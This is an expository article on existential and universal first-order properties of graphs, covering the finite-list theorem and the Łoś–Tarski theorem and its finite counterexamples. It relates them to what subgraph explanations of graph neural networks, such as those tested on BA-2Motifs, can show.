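# Existential and universal first-order properties of graphs, and what subgraph explanations can show about each

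## Graphs, first-order formulas and explanations by subgraph

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about individual things and the relations between them. In a graph, the things are nodes and the main relation is being joined by an edge. Many graph properties are defined by the presence of a small pattern, such as a ring of six carbon atoms in a molecule or three people in a social network who all know each other. Other properties concern the whole graph, for example that everybody in the network knows somebody. Logic makes this difference precise in terms of the quantifiers ("there is", "for all") needed to define the property.

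The difference also matters in practice. People train neural networks to label graphs, for example to classify molecules as toxic or non-toxic, and justify individual labels by pointing to a small subgraph. Whether a subgraph can justify a label depends a good deal on the kind of property the label indicates.

### Graphs and sentences

A graph here is a finite, nonempty set of nodes together with undirected edges, each joining two different nodes. Nodes may carry colours. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and the colours can stand for the chemical elements. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021) treats each colour as a predicate, that is, a set of nodes, so Red(x) is true when x belongs to the set of red nodes. A node may belong to several such sets or to none. Two graphs that differ only in the names of their nodes are isomorphic and have the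 same properties.

The smallest formulas are the atoms: E(x,y) for "x and y are adjacent", x = y for "x and y are the same node", and colour atoms such as Red(x) for "x is red". Longer formulas are built from atoms with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), and the quantifiers ∃x ("there is a node x such that") and ∀x ("for every node x"). The term "first-order" means that variables stand only for single nodes, not for sets of nodes or whole paths.

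The formula Red(x) is neither true nor false of a graph until we specify which node x is. When a quantifier governs every variable, the formula is a sentence, and it is either true or false of each graph. (Logicians often write "formula" for a sentence, which is harmless in phrases like "existential formula".) Every sentence therefore gives a yes/no classifier that labels a graph positive if the sentence is true of it and negative otherwise. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences this way. A property is a set of graphs (Schwarzentruber, 2026, *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*), and a sentence defines the property if it is true of exactly the graphs in the set.

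One trap is worth knowing about early. Different variables may stand for the same node. The sentence

∃x ∃y ∃z (E(x,y) ∧ E(y,z))

looks like a description of a path through three nodes, but a graph with two nodes and one edge already satisfies it: let x and z both be one end of the edge and y the other. To get three nodes one has to add x ≠ z. (There is no need to add x ≠ y, because no node is adjacent to itself.) The same device lets first-order logic count up to any fixed number. "At least p nodes are red" becomes ∃x₁ … ∃xₚ, followed by Red(xᵢ) for every i and xᵢ ≠ xⱼ for every pair. Grohe and Schwarzentruber both give this rewriting, and Grohe points out its cost, which is more variables and more nested quantifiers.

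### Three forms of sentence

Much of what follows turns on the order and kind of the quantifiers in these three sentences.

| Form | Sentence | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | ∃x ∃y E(x,y) | There are two nodes with an edge between them. |
| Universal | ∀x ∀y ∀z ¬(E(x,y) ∧ E(y,z) ∧ E(x,z)) | No three nodes form a triangle. |
| "For all, there is" | ∀x ∃y E(x,y) | Every node has a neighbour. |

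An existential formula is a block of "there is" quantifiers followed by a quantifier-free part. A universal formula has a block of "for all" quantifiers instead. *Forbidden Induced Subgraphs and the Łoś-Tarski Theorem* (Chen and Flum, 2020) uses a slightly more liberal definition that allows quantifiers of the one kind anywhere among the "and"s and "or"s, but one can always move them to the front. The quantifier-free part may contain negation, so "some two different nodes are not adjacent", or ∃x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ ¬E(x,y)), is an existential formula.

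The third row says that each node has a neighbour, and since y may depend on x, different nodes may have different neighbours. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃y ∀x E(x,y), which requires a single node adjacent to every node, including itself, so no graph without loops satisfies it. The first and third rows differ in only one quantifier, and Azzolin and colleagues use them as their running examples. On a graph with three nodes and one edge, the first sentence is true and the third is false because one node has no neighbour.

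Formulas of different forms can define the same property. Chen and Flum give the example of vertex covers, which are sets of nodes that touch every edge. The natural way to write "there is a vertex cover of at most k nodes" uses k "there is" quantifiers followed by two "for all" quantifiers, so the formula is neither existential nor universal. Yet some universal formula defines the same property, though Chen and Flum warn that finding it is by no means trivial. For k = 1 (the working here is not theirs), the property is "one node touches every edge", and it holds exactly when the graph has no triangle and no two disjoint edges, meaning edges without a common end. To see that these conditions are sufficient, suppose a graph meets them and has at least two edges. Two of its edges share an end, say ab and ac. Any further edge must meet both, so it either contains a or is bc, and bc would close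 a triangle. Hence a touches every edge. If the graph has at most one edge, the property clearly holds. "No triangle and no two disjoint edges" is a statement about all choices of four nodes, so a universal formula can express it.

A property is existential if at least one existential formula defines it. One such formula is enough to show that a property is existential, but showing that it is not requires ruling out every existential formula, whatever its length. This takes an argument about graphs rather than a search through formulas.

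Negation swaps the two pure forms. If there is no node with some feature, then every node lacks it, so ¬∃x and ∀x¬ come to the same thing. Grohe even leaves "for all" out of his basic vocabulary and writes it as "not, there is, not". Moving a negation inwards past a block of quantifiers turns each of them into the other kind:

¬∃x ∃y ∃z (x, y, z form a triangle) is equivalent to ∀x ∀y ∀z ¬(x, y, z form a triangle).

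The negation of an existential formula is therefore universal, and vice versa. If an existential formula defines a classifier's positive label, a universal formula defines its negative label, so a good reason for a "yes" may look nothing like a good reason for a "no". The third form still mixes both kinds of quantifier after negation. For example, "not every node has a neighbour" becomes ∃x ∀y ¬E(x,y), "some node has no neighbour".

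### Parts of a graph

"Subgraph" has two meanings, and several results hold for only one of them. As an example graph, we use a triangle with corners a, b and c, plus a fourth node d joined only to c. Its edges are ab, bc, ac and cd.

An induced subgraph consists of some of a graph's nodes and every edge between them. In the drawing, keeping a, b and c gives the triangle, while keeping a, b and d gives the edge ab and the node d, whose only neighbour has been deleted. An ordinary subgraph may also leave out edges between the nodes it keeps. For example, deleting d and the edge ac leaves the path a–b–c, which is an ordinary subgraph but not an induced one, because a and c are adjacent in the drawing. The path a–c–d is induced. Counting the whole drawing, there are 15 induced subgraphs, one for each non-empty set of nodes, and 48 ordinary ones.

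A graph G is an extension of H if H is an induced subgraph of G. An extension of the drawing can add new nodes and connect them to each other and to the old ones in any way, but it must leave the pairs among a, b, c and d as they are. For example, it can add a fifth node e adjacent to all four, but it cannot add the edge bd, because the drawing would then be an ordinary subgraph of the result and no longer an induced one.

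A triangle contains a path on three nodes as an ordinary subgraph but not as an induced subgraph, because an induced subgraph on all three nodes keeps all three edges. Verbitsky and Zhukovskii (2016), in *The Descriptive Complexity of Subgraph Isomorphism without Numerics*, accordingly distinguish two classes for each pattern F, the graphs that contain F as a subgraph and the graphs that contain it as an induced subgraph, and they study the two in separate papers. The universal formula "any two different nodes are adjacent" is true of the triangle abc and all its induced subgraphs, but false of the path a–b–c, which is an ordinary subgraph of the triangle. Logic texts often use "substructure" for the induced kind, while Chen and Flum use it for the ordinary kind and add "induced" when they mean the other.

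### Graph neural networks and their explainers

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a label in rounds, called layers. Each node v starts with a vector x(v) that encodes its colours, and each layer replaces that vector by a new one computed from the old vector and the vectors of the neighbours. In the simple version that Schwarzentruber teaches, the rule is

new x(v) = α( A·x(v) + B·(sum of x(u) over all neighbours u of v) + b ),

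where training fixes the matrices A and B and the vector b, which are the same for all nodes, and α is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0. After the last layer a readout adds up the vectors of all nodes, and the answer is "yes" if a weighted sum of the result reaches a threshold. As a toy case, give every node of the four-node drawing the number 1 and use one layer that only adds up the neighbours. Nodes a and b get 2, c gets 3, d gets 1, and the readout gives 8, which is twice the number of edges. With the threshold at 1, this network answers "yes" on exactly the graphs that have an edge, so it is the same classifier as ∃x ∃y E(x,y). Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, study a stronger design with a readout in every layer, so that each node's new vector also depends on the vectors of all nodes,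 near or far. They count a network as capturing a property only if it accepts exactly the cases that have the property. One fixed set of weights has to be right on graphs of every size, which is a demanding standard, and not every first-order sentence has a GNN that meets it.

A chemist cannot tell from a trained network's weights why a molecule got its label, so an explainer returns a subgraph as the reason. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of the same name that takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions and returns a small subgraph and a few node features. The method assigns every edge a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent to keep the predicted label probable and the total weight low, and then discards the edges with low weights. It picked out NO₂ groups and rings in molecules, and star-shaped structures in Reddit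 threads. Self-explainable GNNs select the subgraph within the network itself. In the notation of Azzolin and colleagues, the label is g(G) = f(q(G)), where an extractor q picks a subgraph of G and a classifier f computes the label from that subgraph. The subgraph serves as the explanation because it is enough to produce the label. However, it may not be enough for a human reader, and there are several competing definitions of when a subgraph counts as an explanation.

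Most of these methods work with ordinary subgraphs. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (2023) defines an explanation as a compact subgraph made of some of the nodes and some of the edges, which need not include every edge between the chosen nodes. Self-explainable GNNs commonly use extractors that score edges. These return a set of edges with their end nodes, so a node without neighbours can never appear in an explanation. Other extractors score nodes. Azzolin and colleagues also let a subgraph drop some or all of the node features, so an explanation may include a red node without its colour.

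If a classifier tests whether a graph has a red node and answers "yes", showing a red node with its colour is enough to justify the answer, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. If it tests whether the graph is free of triangles and answers "yes", there is no obvious part to show, because any triangle-free part could also belong to a graph with a triangle elsewhere. If it tests whether every node has a neighbour, a single edge classified on its own gets the answer "yes", even though it carries no information about any node except its two endpoints. The question is therefore which properties allow part of a graph to be a reason for the label given to the whole.

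## What existential formulas can say: the presence of stars, cliques and other motifs

To express a motif, meaning any fixed small graph, as an existential formula, we give each node a variable and state what must hold between the nodes. The literature on explanations often uses "motif" more narrowly. *MotifExplainer* (Yu and Gao, 2022) reserves it for patterns that recur in graphs and are closely tied to their function, such as rings in molecules. The formulas below capture only a motif's presence, because a sentence is true or false of one graph at a time, while recurrence across a dataset is a fact about many graphs.

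### From motif to formula

A star with three leaves has a centre x and leaves y, z and w:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (E(x,y) ∧ E(x,z) ∧ E(x,w) ∧ y ≠ z ∧ y ≠ w ∧ z ≠ w).

Stars are a standard test case for explainers. For example, *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) uses a dataset of discussion threads in which nodes are users, edges are interactions, and a star is the correct explanation.

All three inequalities are necessary. Azzolin and colleagues shorten the formula by writing the chain x ≠ y ≠ z ≠ w. They obviously mean four different nodes, but read literally, the chain compares only adjacent variables, so y and w may be the same node. In the path b–a–c, let x be a, z be c, and both y and w be b. Every condition in the literal version holds, although a has only two neighbours. The literal version defines the property "some node has at least two neighbours", for which three variables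 are enough. Python evaluates `x != y != z != w` the same way, so the mistake is easy to copy into code.

A k-clique is a set of k nodes that are all adjacent to each other. Its formula is

∃x₁ … ∃xₖ (E(xᵢ,xⱼ) for every pair i < j),

with k variables and k(k−1)/2 edge atoms, which makes three atoms for a triangle and ten for a five-clique. Inequalities would be redundant here, because all the nodes are adjacent.

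Colours come in as extra atoms. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, give the NO₂ group as the explanation for mutagenic molecules in MUTAG, a dataset of molecules with labels for their mutagenic effect. A first attempt at a formula for the group is

∃x ∃y ∃z (Nitrogen(x) ∧ Oxygen(y) ∧ Oxygen(z) ∧ y ≠ z ∧ E(x,y) ∧ E(x,z)).

This formula is slightly too broad, because it is also true of alkyl nitrites (R–O–N=O), whose nitrogen atom also has two oxygen neighbours. Adding a fourth variable for a carbon atom next to the nitrogen excludes them. (The chemistry here is not from Luo and colleagues.) Edges can also have colours if the type of bond matters. *A dynamic data structure for counting subgraphs in sparse graphs* (Dvořák and Tůma, 2012) treats each edge colour as another two-place relation alongside E.

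The formula for "at least m red nodes" in the previous section describes an unusual motif, which has m red nodes and no condition on the edges.

Existential formulas also combine. "A triangle or a star with three leaves" becomes

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w ( triangle(x,y,z) ∨ star(x,y,z,w) ),

where triangle and star abbreviate the quantifier-free parts. The two motifs can share variables because only one of them has to be present. If the graph is a single triangle, w has nothing to do and may stand for any node. "A triangle and a star" needs seven variables, three for the one and four for the other, because the two may sit in different places. They may also overlap, unless further inequalities forbid it.

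### Every existential formula amounts to a finite list

These examples all describe a motif or a choice between motifs. No existential formula, however contorted, can do anything else:

*A property is definable by an existential formula with k variables exactly when there is a finite list of graphs, each with at most k nodes, such that a graph has the property if and only if it contains one of the listed graphs as an induced subgraph.*

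Chen and Flum prove the corresponding statement for universal formulas, where the listed graphs are forbidden instead of required, and call the connection folklore. Negating both sides gives the statement above. Dvořák and Tůma prove the existential statement directly, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

Let the formula be ∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ψ, with no quantifiers in ψ. Up to isomorphism, there are finitely many coloured graphs with at most k nodes. The list consists of those that satisfy the formula.

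If the formula is true of a graph G, then G has nodes a₁, …, aₖ, possibly with repetitions, that make ψ true. Let H be the subgraph they induce. The truth of ψ depends only on which of these nodes are equal, which are adjacent and which colours they have, and all of that is the same in H as in G. So the formula is true of H, and since H has at most k nodes, it is on the list. Conversely, suppose G contains a listed graph H as an induced subgraph. Some nodes of H make ψ true in H, and they also make ψ true in G because they have the same colours and the same edges between them there.

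To go from a list back to a formula, describe each listed graph completely. For every pair of variables, state that the nodes are different and whether they are adjacent, and for every variable state which colours the node has and which it lacks. Then join the descriptions with "or". (For an empty list, ∃x (x ≠ x) will do, which is true of no graph.)

Take "contains a path on three nodes", in the ordinary sense of subgraph:

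∃x ∃y ∃z (E(x,y) ∧ E(y,z) ∧ x ≠ z).

Without colours there are seven graphs on at most three nodes: the single node, two nodes with or without an edge, and three nodes with zero, one, two or three edges. The formula needs a node with two different neighbours, so the list consists of the path and the triangle. Adding ¬E(x,z) removes the triangle. If we remove x ≠ z instead, the list grows to four graphs: the single edge, three nodes with one edge, the path and the triangle. The last three all contain an edge as an induced subgraph, so we can drop them and keep only the single edge. The formula without x ≠ z is therefore equivalent to "there is an edge".

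The star with three leaves gives a list of four graphs, formed by adding edges between the leaves. With no added edges the graph is the star itself, with one it is the paw (a triangle with a fourth node attached to one corner), with two it is the diamond (a four-clique with one edge missing), and with three it is the four-clique. Chen and Flum's first example of a list concerns the opposite property, that no node has more than d neighbours. They characterise the graphs with this property by forbidding every graph on d + 2 nodes in which some node has d + 1 neighbours. For d = 2, the forbidden graphs are the same four.

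Such a list is rarely practical to write out, since there are 34 graphs on five nodes and about 12 million on ten, even without colours. It is mainly useful in proofs. It shows, for instance, that if a graph has an existential property, so does every extension of the graph. It also shows that k − 1 variables are too few to express the presence of a k-clique. If they were enough, every listed graph would have at most k − 1 nodes. A k-clique would have to contain one of them, which would itself be a smaller clique, so the formula would also be true of a graph without any k-clique.

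Verbitsky and Zhukovskii (2018), in *Tight Bounds on the Asymptotic Descriptive Complexity of Subgraph Isomorphism*, point out that no first-order formula with fewer than k variables can express the presence of a k-clique, whatever its mix of quantifiers. Any such formula has the same truth value on the k-clique and the (k − 1)-clique. The same pair of graphs shows that every motif F on k nodes requires at least k variables, if F need not be an induced subgraph, since the k-clique contains F and the smaller clique has too few nodes.

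### Three meanings of "contains"

A motif can occur in a graph in three senses, and the formulas for these senses differ in what they negate. Dvořák and Tůma define all three using a map that sends each node of the motif to a node of the graph.

A homomorphism from a motif to a graph only has to send adjacent nodes to adjacent nodes, so the formula needs only edge atoms. Two non-adjacent nodes of the motif may map to the same node of the graph. For an ordinary subgraph, different nodes must also map to different nodes, so the formula adds an inequality for each pair of variables. For an induced subgraph, non-adjacent nodes must also map to non-adjacent nodes, so the formula adds a negated edge atom for each missing edge of the motif.

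The three formulas for the five-cycle start from the same five edge atoms: E(x₁,x₂), E(x₂,x₃), E(x₃,x₄), E(x₄,x₅) and E(x₅,x₁). The house in the table is a square with a triangular roof.

| Sense of "contains a five-cycle" | What the formula negates | Triangle | House | Five-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic image | nothing | true | true | true |
| Ordinary subgraph | equalities | false | true | true |
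| Induced subgraph | equalities and edges | false | false | true |

A triangle satisfies the five-cycle formula without inequalities because the walk a, b, a, b, c and back to a takes five steps along edges, which is all the formula requires. The four-cycle formula without inequalities is true of every graph with an edge, since one can walk a, b, a, b and back to a along a single edge. For cliques, the three formulas are equivalent because adjacent nodes are always different and a clique has no missing edges.

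If an existential formula contains no negated edge atoms, adding an edge to a graph can never make the formula false, because the old witness still works. This holds even if the formula negates equalities. A formula with negated edge atoms can become false when an edge is added. For example, adding a chord to an induced five-cycle means the cycle is no longer induced, and deleting the chord makes it induced again. An explainer that deletes edges can therefore create a motif that the original graph did not contain.

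A formula can negate some of the missing edges and leave others open. For example, it can require a star in which the leaves y and z are not adjacent, without specifying whether the other two pairs of leaves are adjacent. The star, the paw and the diamond satisfy this formula, but the four-clique does not.

### The house and the five-cycle

This matters for BA-2Motifs, one of the most popular benchmarks for explainers, which Luo and colleagues introduced. It is a synthetic dataset of 1,000 graphs, each consisting of a random base graph and one attached motif. The base comes from the Barabási–Albert model, which adds nodes one by one and tends to connect them to nodes that already have many neighbours. The motif is a house in half of the graphs and a five-node cycle in the other half, and the task is to tell which. The benchmark is still in use. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph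 Neural Networks* (2026), a three-layer GNN trained on 800 of the graphs labels the other 200 all correctly.

A house is a five-cycle with one chord. Label its roof t, its upper corners l and r, and its lower corners p and q, so that its edges are tl, tr, lr, lp, rq and pq. The outside edges form the five-cycle t–l–p–q–r–t, and the remaining edge, lr, is the chord. The ordinary formula for a five-cycle, with its inequalities but without negated edges, is therefore true of both classes in BA-2Motifs and cannot distinguish them.

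No other existential formula without negated edges can pick out the cycle class either. (This argument and the remarks on the dataset that follow are not in the sources.) If such a formula is true of a base graph with a five-cycle attached, it stays true after a chord is added to the cycle, but the attached motif is then a house. Such a formula can pick out the house class if it lists the six edges of the house and requires its five vertices to be distinct, as long as the base graph contains no house.

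To pick out only the cycles, one has to add ¬E for the five pairs of vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. The chord of a house violates one of these conditions. Under the list theorem, the ordinary formula for a five-cycle has a list of eight graphs, one for each way of adding chords (including none) up to isomorphism, and the house is one of them, while the induced formula's list contains only the five-cycle itself.

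On BA-2Motifs, much simpler formulas probably work as well. Yu and Gao report averages of 25 nodes and 25.48 edges. A connected graph with 25 nodes has 24 edges if it has no cycle, 25 if its only cycle is a five-cycle, and 26 if its only cycles are those of a house. The reported average is close to the midpoint of the last two, so the base graphs can contain few cycles, if any. If they contain none, "contains a triangle" identifies the houses with three variables, and "contains an induced four-cycle" does so with four. One could even count edges, 26 against 25, as the toy network in the previous section does, and the GNN in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* has a similar design. Perfect accuracy on BA-2Motifs is therefore compatible with several different existential properties and does not show that the network recognises whole houses.

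### The cost of testing

An obvious way to test whether a graph satisfies an existential formula is to try every assignment of nodes to its k variables and check the quantifier-free part each time. A graph with n nodes has nᵏ assignments, and for a fixed formula each check takes a fixed amount of work. With five variables, a 25-node graph has just under ten million assignments, which a computer can check quickly, but a graph with a thousand nodes has 10¹⁵.

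Some algorithms are faster than brute force, but in general they only lower the exponent by a constant factor. *On the First-Order Complexity of Induced Subgraph Isomorphism* (Verbitsky and Zhukovskii, 2017) reviews them. Triangles can be found by squaring the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of adjacent nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Each entry of the square counts the common neighbours of two nodes, so a triangle exists exactly when some adjacent pair has at least one. Fast matrix multiplication takes time n^ω, with ω below 2.373, compared with n³ for brute force. The search for a larger motif can be reduced to a search for triangles. For six-cliques, for example, the algorithm builds a new graph whose nodes are the edges of the old one, and joins two of them when their four ends form a four-clique. A triangle in the new graph then corresponds to a six-clique in the old one. The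 new graph has up to about n² nodes, so the search takes time of roughly n^4.75 instead of n⁶. For a motif with k nodes, the exponent is about 0.79k.

The exponent probably has to keep growing with k. An algorithm that finds k-cliques in time n^o(k), whose exponent grows slower than linearly in k (for example, as √k), would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This unproven but widely believed hypothesis states, roughly, that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of propositional formulas with three literals per clause in less than exponential time. Dvořák and Tůma cite a related result that makes even a running time of f(k)·nᶜ unlikely, where c is a constant and f is any function. Since the k-clique formula is existential, these limits apply to any general method for testing existential formulas.

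Many motifs take far less time to find than cliques. For ordinary subgraphs, Verbitsky and Zhukovskii quote a time bound of 2^O(k)·n^(t+1)·log n, where t is the motif's treewidth, a measure of how far the motif is from being a tree. Trees have treewidth 1, cycles 2 and the k-clique k − 1. Searching for a path on k nodes thus takes about n² log n steps for every k, although the constant factor grows quickly with k. Induced paths are harder to find. Finding one on 2a − 1 nodes is at least as hard as finding an a-clique, so an induced path on 19 nodes is no easier to find than a ten-clique. This is because the formula for an induced path includes negated edge atoms, which require the search to check that nodes far apart on the path are not adjacent.

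The number of variables is also a poor guide to how hard a particular motif is to find. A star with s leaves needs s + 1 variables in any first-order formula, but a program can find one by counting each node's neighbours. Some motifs need fewer variables than they have nodes, because a formula can reuse variables. In their work on induced subgraphs, Verbitsky and Zhukovskii define "contains an induced paw" with three variables, although the paw has four nodes. Their sentence requires a node v in a triangle, a node u at distance two from v, and a neighbour of v that is not adjacent to u. It has six quantifiers, all of them "there is", and would need six different variables if they were all moved to the front. Checking a first-order sentence on a graph with n nodes takes time at most about n to the power of the number of distinct variables, so using three variables instead of four lowers this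 bound from n⁴ to n³. The paw and its complement are the only four-node motifs that can be defined with three variables.

Knowing that a graph is connected can also reduce the number of variables needed. A connected graph contains an induced path on three nodes exactly when it has two different nodes that are not adjacent, because a shortest path between them has at least two edges and its first three nodes form an induced path. So the formula ∃x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ ¬E(x,y)), which uses only two variables, is enough. For ordinary subgraphs, Verbitsky and Zhukovskii found infinitely many motifs on k nodes for which about 2k/3 variables suffice on large connected graphs, and proved that this is essentially the best possible for any connected motif.

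The worst case hardly matters for molecules, because an atom forms only a few bonds. On graphs with a bounded number of neighbours per node, and also on planar graphs, algorithms can test any fixed existential formula in time proportional to n. Dvořák and Tůma designed a data structure for such sparse graphs that keeps count of the induced copies of a motif as edges are added and deleted. Reading the count and deleting an edge each take constant time. Adding an edge takes time that, averaged over many steps, is a power of log n. The exponent depends on the motif and is nine for a motif on five nodes.

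## Why no universal formula can be rewritten as an existential one

The natural formula for "no three nodes form a triangle" is universal, but an existential formula might also define this property. The vertex-cover example showed that a natural formula can have an equivalent of a very different form that is hard to guess. To prove that no existential formula defines triangle-freeness, we need a feature that every existential property has and triangle-freeness lacks.

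### Adding nodes

If an existential formula is true in a graph, it stays true in every extension of that graph. This already followed from the finite-list theorem, but there is also a direct argument. Adding nodes leaves the witness in place, with the same colours and the same edges between its nodes, so it still makes the formula true.

To show that a property is not existential, it is therefore enough to find a graph that has it and an extension of that graph that lacks it. One such pair rules out existential formulas of every length.

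For the three standard examples, we can start from a graph with a single red node. It contains no triangle, all its nodes are red, and every two different nodes are joined (trivially, since it has only one node).

- Add two nodes, joined to the red node and to each other. The result is a triangle, so "triangle-free" is not existential.
- Add a blue node. Now "all nodes are red" is false.
- Add a node without neighbours. Now "every two nodes are joined" is false.

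The larger graph has to be an extension of the smaller one. Adding an edge between two old nodes can also make an existential formula with negated edge atoms false, so it would not show that the universal formula has no existential equivalent.

### Deleting nodes

Universal properties, by contrast, survive the deletion of nodes. Suppose ∀x₁ … ∀xₖ ψ is true of G, and we delete some but not all of its nodes. Any k nodes chosen from the remaining graph were already in G, with the same colours and the same edges, so ψ is true of them. "There is an edge" is therefore not universal, because it is true of a graph with two nodes joined by an edge but becomes false when one of them is deleted.

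A universal formula with k variables amounts to a finite list of forbidden induced subgraphs, by the negative form of the finite-list theorem. The list consists of the graphs with at most k nodes for which the formula is false. If red is the only colour, "triangle-free" forbids four graphs, the triangles with zero, one, two and three red nodes. "All nodes are red" forbids one, a single node that is not red. "Every two nodes are joined" forbids three, the non-adjacent pairs with zero, one and two red nodes.

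Such lists let us compare universal formulas mechanically. Two universal formulas with at most ℓ variables each are equivalent if they agree on every graph with at most ℓ nodes. Chen and Flum note that, as a consequence, two universal formulas that agree on all finite graphs also agree on all infinite ones.

Every property of finite graphs that survives deletion can be defined by a list of forbidden graphs, namely all the graphs that lack it, but no finite list may be enough. *Syntax vs. Semantics on Finite Structures* (Alechina and Gurevich, 1997) mentions the graphs without cycles. Deleting nodes never creates a cycle, so "has no cycle" survives deletion. But deleting a node from a cycle leaves a path, which has no cycle and so cannot be forbidden. No smaller graph on the list can therefore exclude the cycle, and the list needs a separate entry for each cycle length. Hence no universal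 formula defines "has no cycle", and no existential formula defines "has a cycle", although "has a cycle" survives every extension. In fact, no first-order formula defines either property.

Alechina and Gurevich show that a property of finite graphs is existential exactly when it is preserved under extension and has only finitely many minimal graphs, up to isomorphism. A graph is minimal for a property if it has the property but deleting any non-empty set of nodes removes it. The minimal graphs for "has a cycle" are the cycles, and there are infinitely many of them, so the property is not existential.

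### Side by side

The three examples above needed three different extensions. A general argument (which is not from the papers cited here) deals with all universal formulas together:

*If a property is both existential and universal, then either every graph has it or no graph has it.*

Suppose some graph G has the property, and let H be any graph. The disjoint union of G and H, which has no edges between the two, is an extension of G, so it also has the property because the property is existential. Deleting all the nodes of G from the union leaves H, which has the property because the property is universal. Since H was arbitrary, every graph has the property.

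A universal formula has an existential equivalent only if it is true of every graph or of none. For example, ∀x (x = x) and ∃x (x = x) are both true of every graph, and ∀x (x ≠ x) and ∃x (x ≠ x) are both true of none.

Without colours, an even shorter proof works. A single node is an induced subgraph of every graph, so we can delete all but one node of G and then extend that node to H. With colours this can fail, because neither a single red node nor a single blue node is an extension of the other. The disjoint union avoids this problem.

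The same construction works from any starting graph. Let H be a graph that lacks some universal property. For every graph G that has the property, the disjoint union of G and H lacks it, since otherwise deleting G's nodes would leave H with the property. For example, adding a separate triangle to a triangle-free graph makes it no longer triangle-free, whether it has one node or a million. The theorem also implies that if an existential formula defines a classifier's positive label, and both labels occur, then no existential formula defines the negative label.

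The argument assumes that the disjoint union is one of the graphs under consideration. In a dataset where each graph is either entirely red or entirely blue, "some node is red" and "every node is red" are true of the same graphs. BA-2Motifs, the benchmark of houses and five-cycles, has the same problem, less obviously. If the base graphs contain neither motif, "there is an induced five-cycle" and "there is no house" are true of the same 500 graphs, although the first property is existential and the second universal. A graph with both motifs would have the first property and lack the second, but the dataset contains no such graph. Accuracy on BA-2Motifs therefore cannot show which of the two properties a network has learned.

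### The Łoś–Tarski theorem

Every existential sentence survives extension. The converse is much harder to prove, and Jerzy Łoś and Alfred Tarski proved it in 1954–55, according to *A Generalization of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem* (2018). *When Locality Meets Preservation* (2022) states the result for extensions: a first-order sentence survives extension over all structures if and only if it is equivalent to an existential sentence. A structure is a finite or infinite set of elements with any fixed set of relations between them, such as a graph. A matching version holds for deletion and universal sentences.

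The theorem can show that a universal formula exists before anyone has written it down. For example, the natural formula for "there is a vertex cover of at most k nodes" uses both existential and universal quantifiers. But if we delete nodes from a graph with such a cover, the remaining cover nodes still touch every remaining edge. This holds for infinite graphs as well as finite ones, so by the theorem some universal formula must define the property.

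Chen and Flum also describe a way to find the formula. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if two first-order sentences are equivalent over all structures, there is a formal proof that they are. A program can therefore search through all universal formulas and formal proofs until it finds a proof that one of the formulas is equivalent to the given sentence. The search always ends, but it may take a very long time.

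### The converse fails on finite structures

The graphs that people classify are finite, so it would be useful if the theorem held when restricted to finite structures. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes conjectured in 1958 that it does, but William Tait disproved the conjecture a year later, as *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023) recounts. Yuri Gurevich and Saharon Shelah gave another counterexample in 1984, which Alechina and Gurevich later simplified.

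The simplified version concerns structures with two relations, < and S, and two named elements, a and b. Consider these conditions:

1. The relation < arranges all the elements in a line.
2. S(x,y) holds only if y comes directly after x in the line.
3. The first element is a, the last is b, and they are different.

The sentence means that if all three conditions hold, every element before b has an S-link to some element. By condition 2, that element must be the next one in the line. The conclusion therefore requires every S-link to be present, which the conditions do not require.

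The sentence remains true when a finite structure that satisfies it is extended. Suppose it is true of a finite structure M, and we add some elements. If M violates one of the three conditions, the extension violates it too, because all three are universal. Otherwise M is a complete chain from a to b, with an S-link between each element and the next. A new element that comes before a or after b violates condition 3, and one that has no place in the line violates condition 1. Any other new element lies between two neighbouring elements of the chain, which violates condition 2 because those two have an S-link. In every case the "if" part is false in the extension, so the sentence is true.

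No existential formula is equivalent to this sentence on finite structures. Suppose one with k variables were, and take a complete chain with more than k + 2 elements. The sentence is true of the chain, so the existential formula has a witness there. The existential formula stays true if we delete every element except the witness, a and b. The remaining elements still satisfy the three conditions, but at least one has lost the next element in the chain and so has no S-link. The original sentence is therefore false in the smaller structure, which contradicts the equivalence.

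An infinite chain shows why this does not contradict the Łoś–Tarski theorem. The chain begins 0, 1, 2, … and ends …, −2, −1, with S-links between all neighbours, and the sentence is true of it. Suppose we insert a new element after all the numbers of the first part and before all those of the second. It does not separate any linked pair, so the three conditions still hold, but it has no S-link, so the sentence becomes false. The sentence is therefore not preserved under extension over all structures.

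Tait's counterexample depends on the relation S. *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* summarises it as a sentence expressing that a linear order with a first element also has a last one. Taken literally, that sentence would not be a counterexample, because every finite linear order has a last element. On finite structures, it is either equivalent to "this is a linear order", which a universal formula can express, or true of everything.

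### The failure in plain graphs

An order with S-links is not an undirected graph, so the counterexample leaves open whether the theorem holds for finite graphs. The theorem does hold for finite structures with only colours and named elements. Alechina and Gurevich sketch a counterexample with a single two-place relation, but it uses loops (elements related to themselves). Chen and Flum point out that the class in this counterexample contains no undirected loopless graphs.

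Chen and Flum closed this gap by encoding orderings in ordinary graphs. They work with deletion and universal formulas, and the result carries over to extension and existential formulas by negation. Each element a of the ordering becomes two nodes, a and a companion a′. The order is encoded by making a′ adjacent to b exactly when a comes before b. A five-cycle through a node marks it as the first element, and a seven-cycle marks it as the last. Cycles of length nine and eleven distinguish original nodes from companions. A path of length 17 with a 13-cycle attached connects each element to the next, and a similar path with a 15-cycle connects it to its companion. The edges that encode the order form only even cycles, and any cycle that runs along one of the long paths has length at least 17, so none of the marks can arise by accident.

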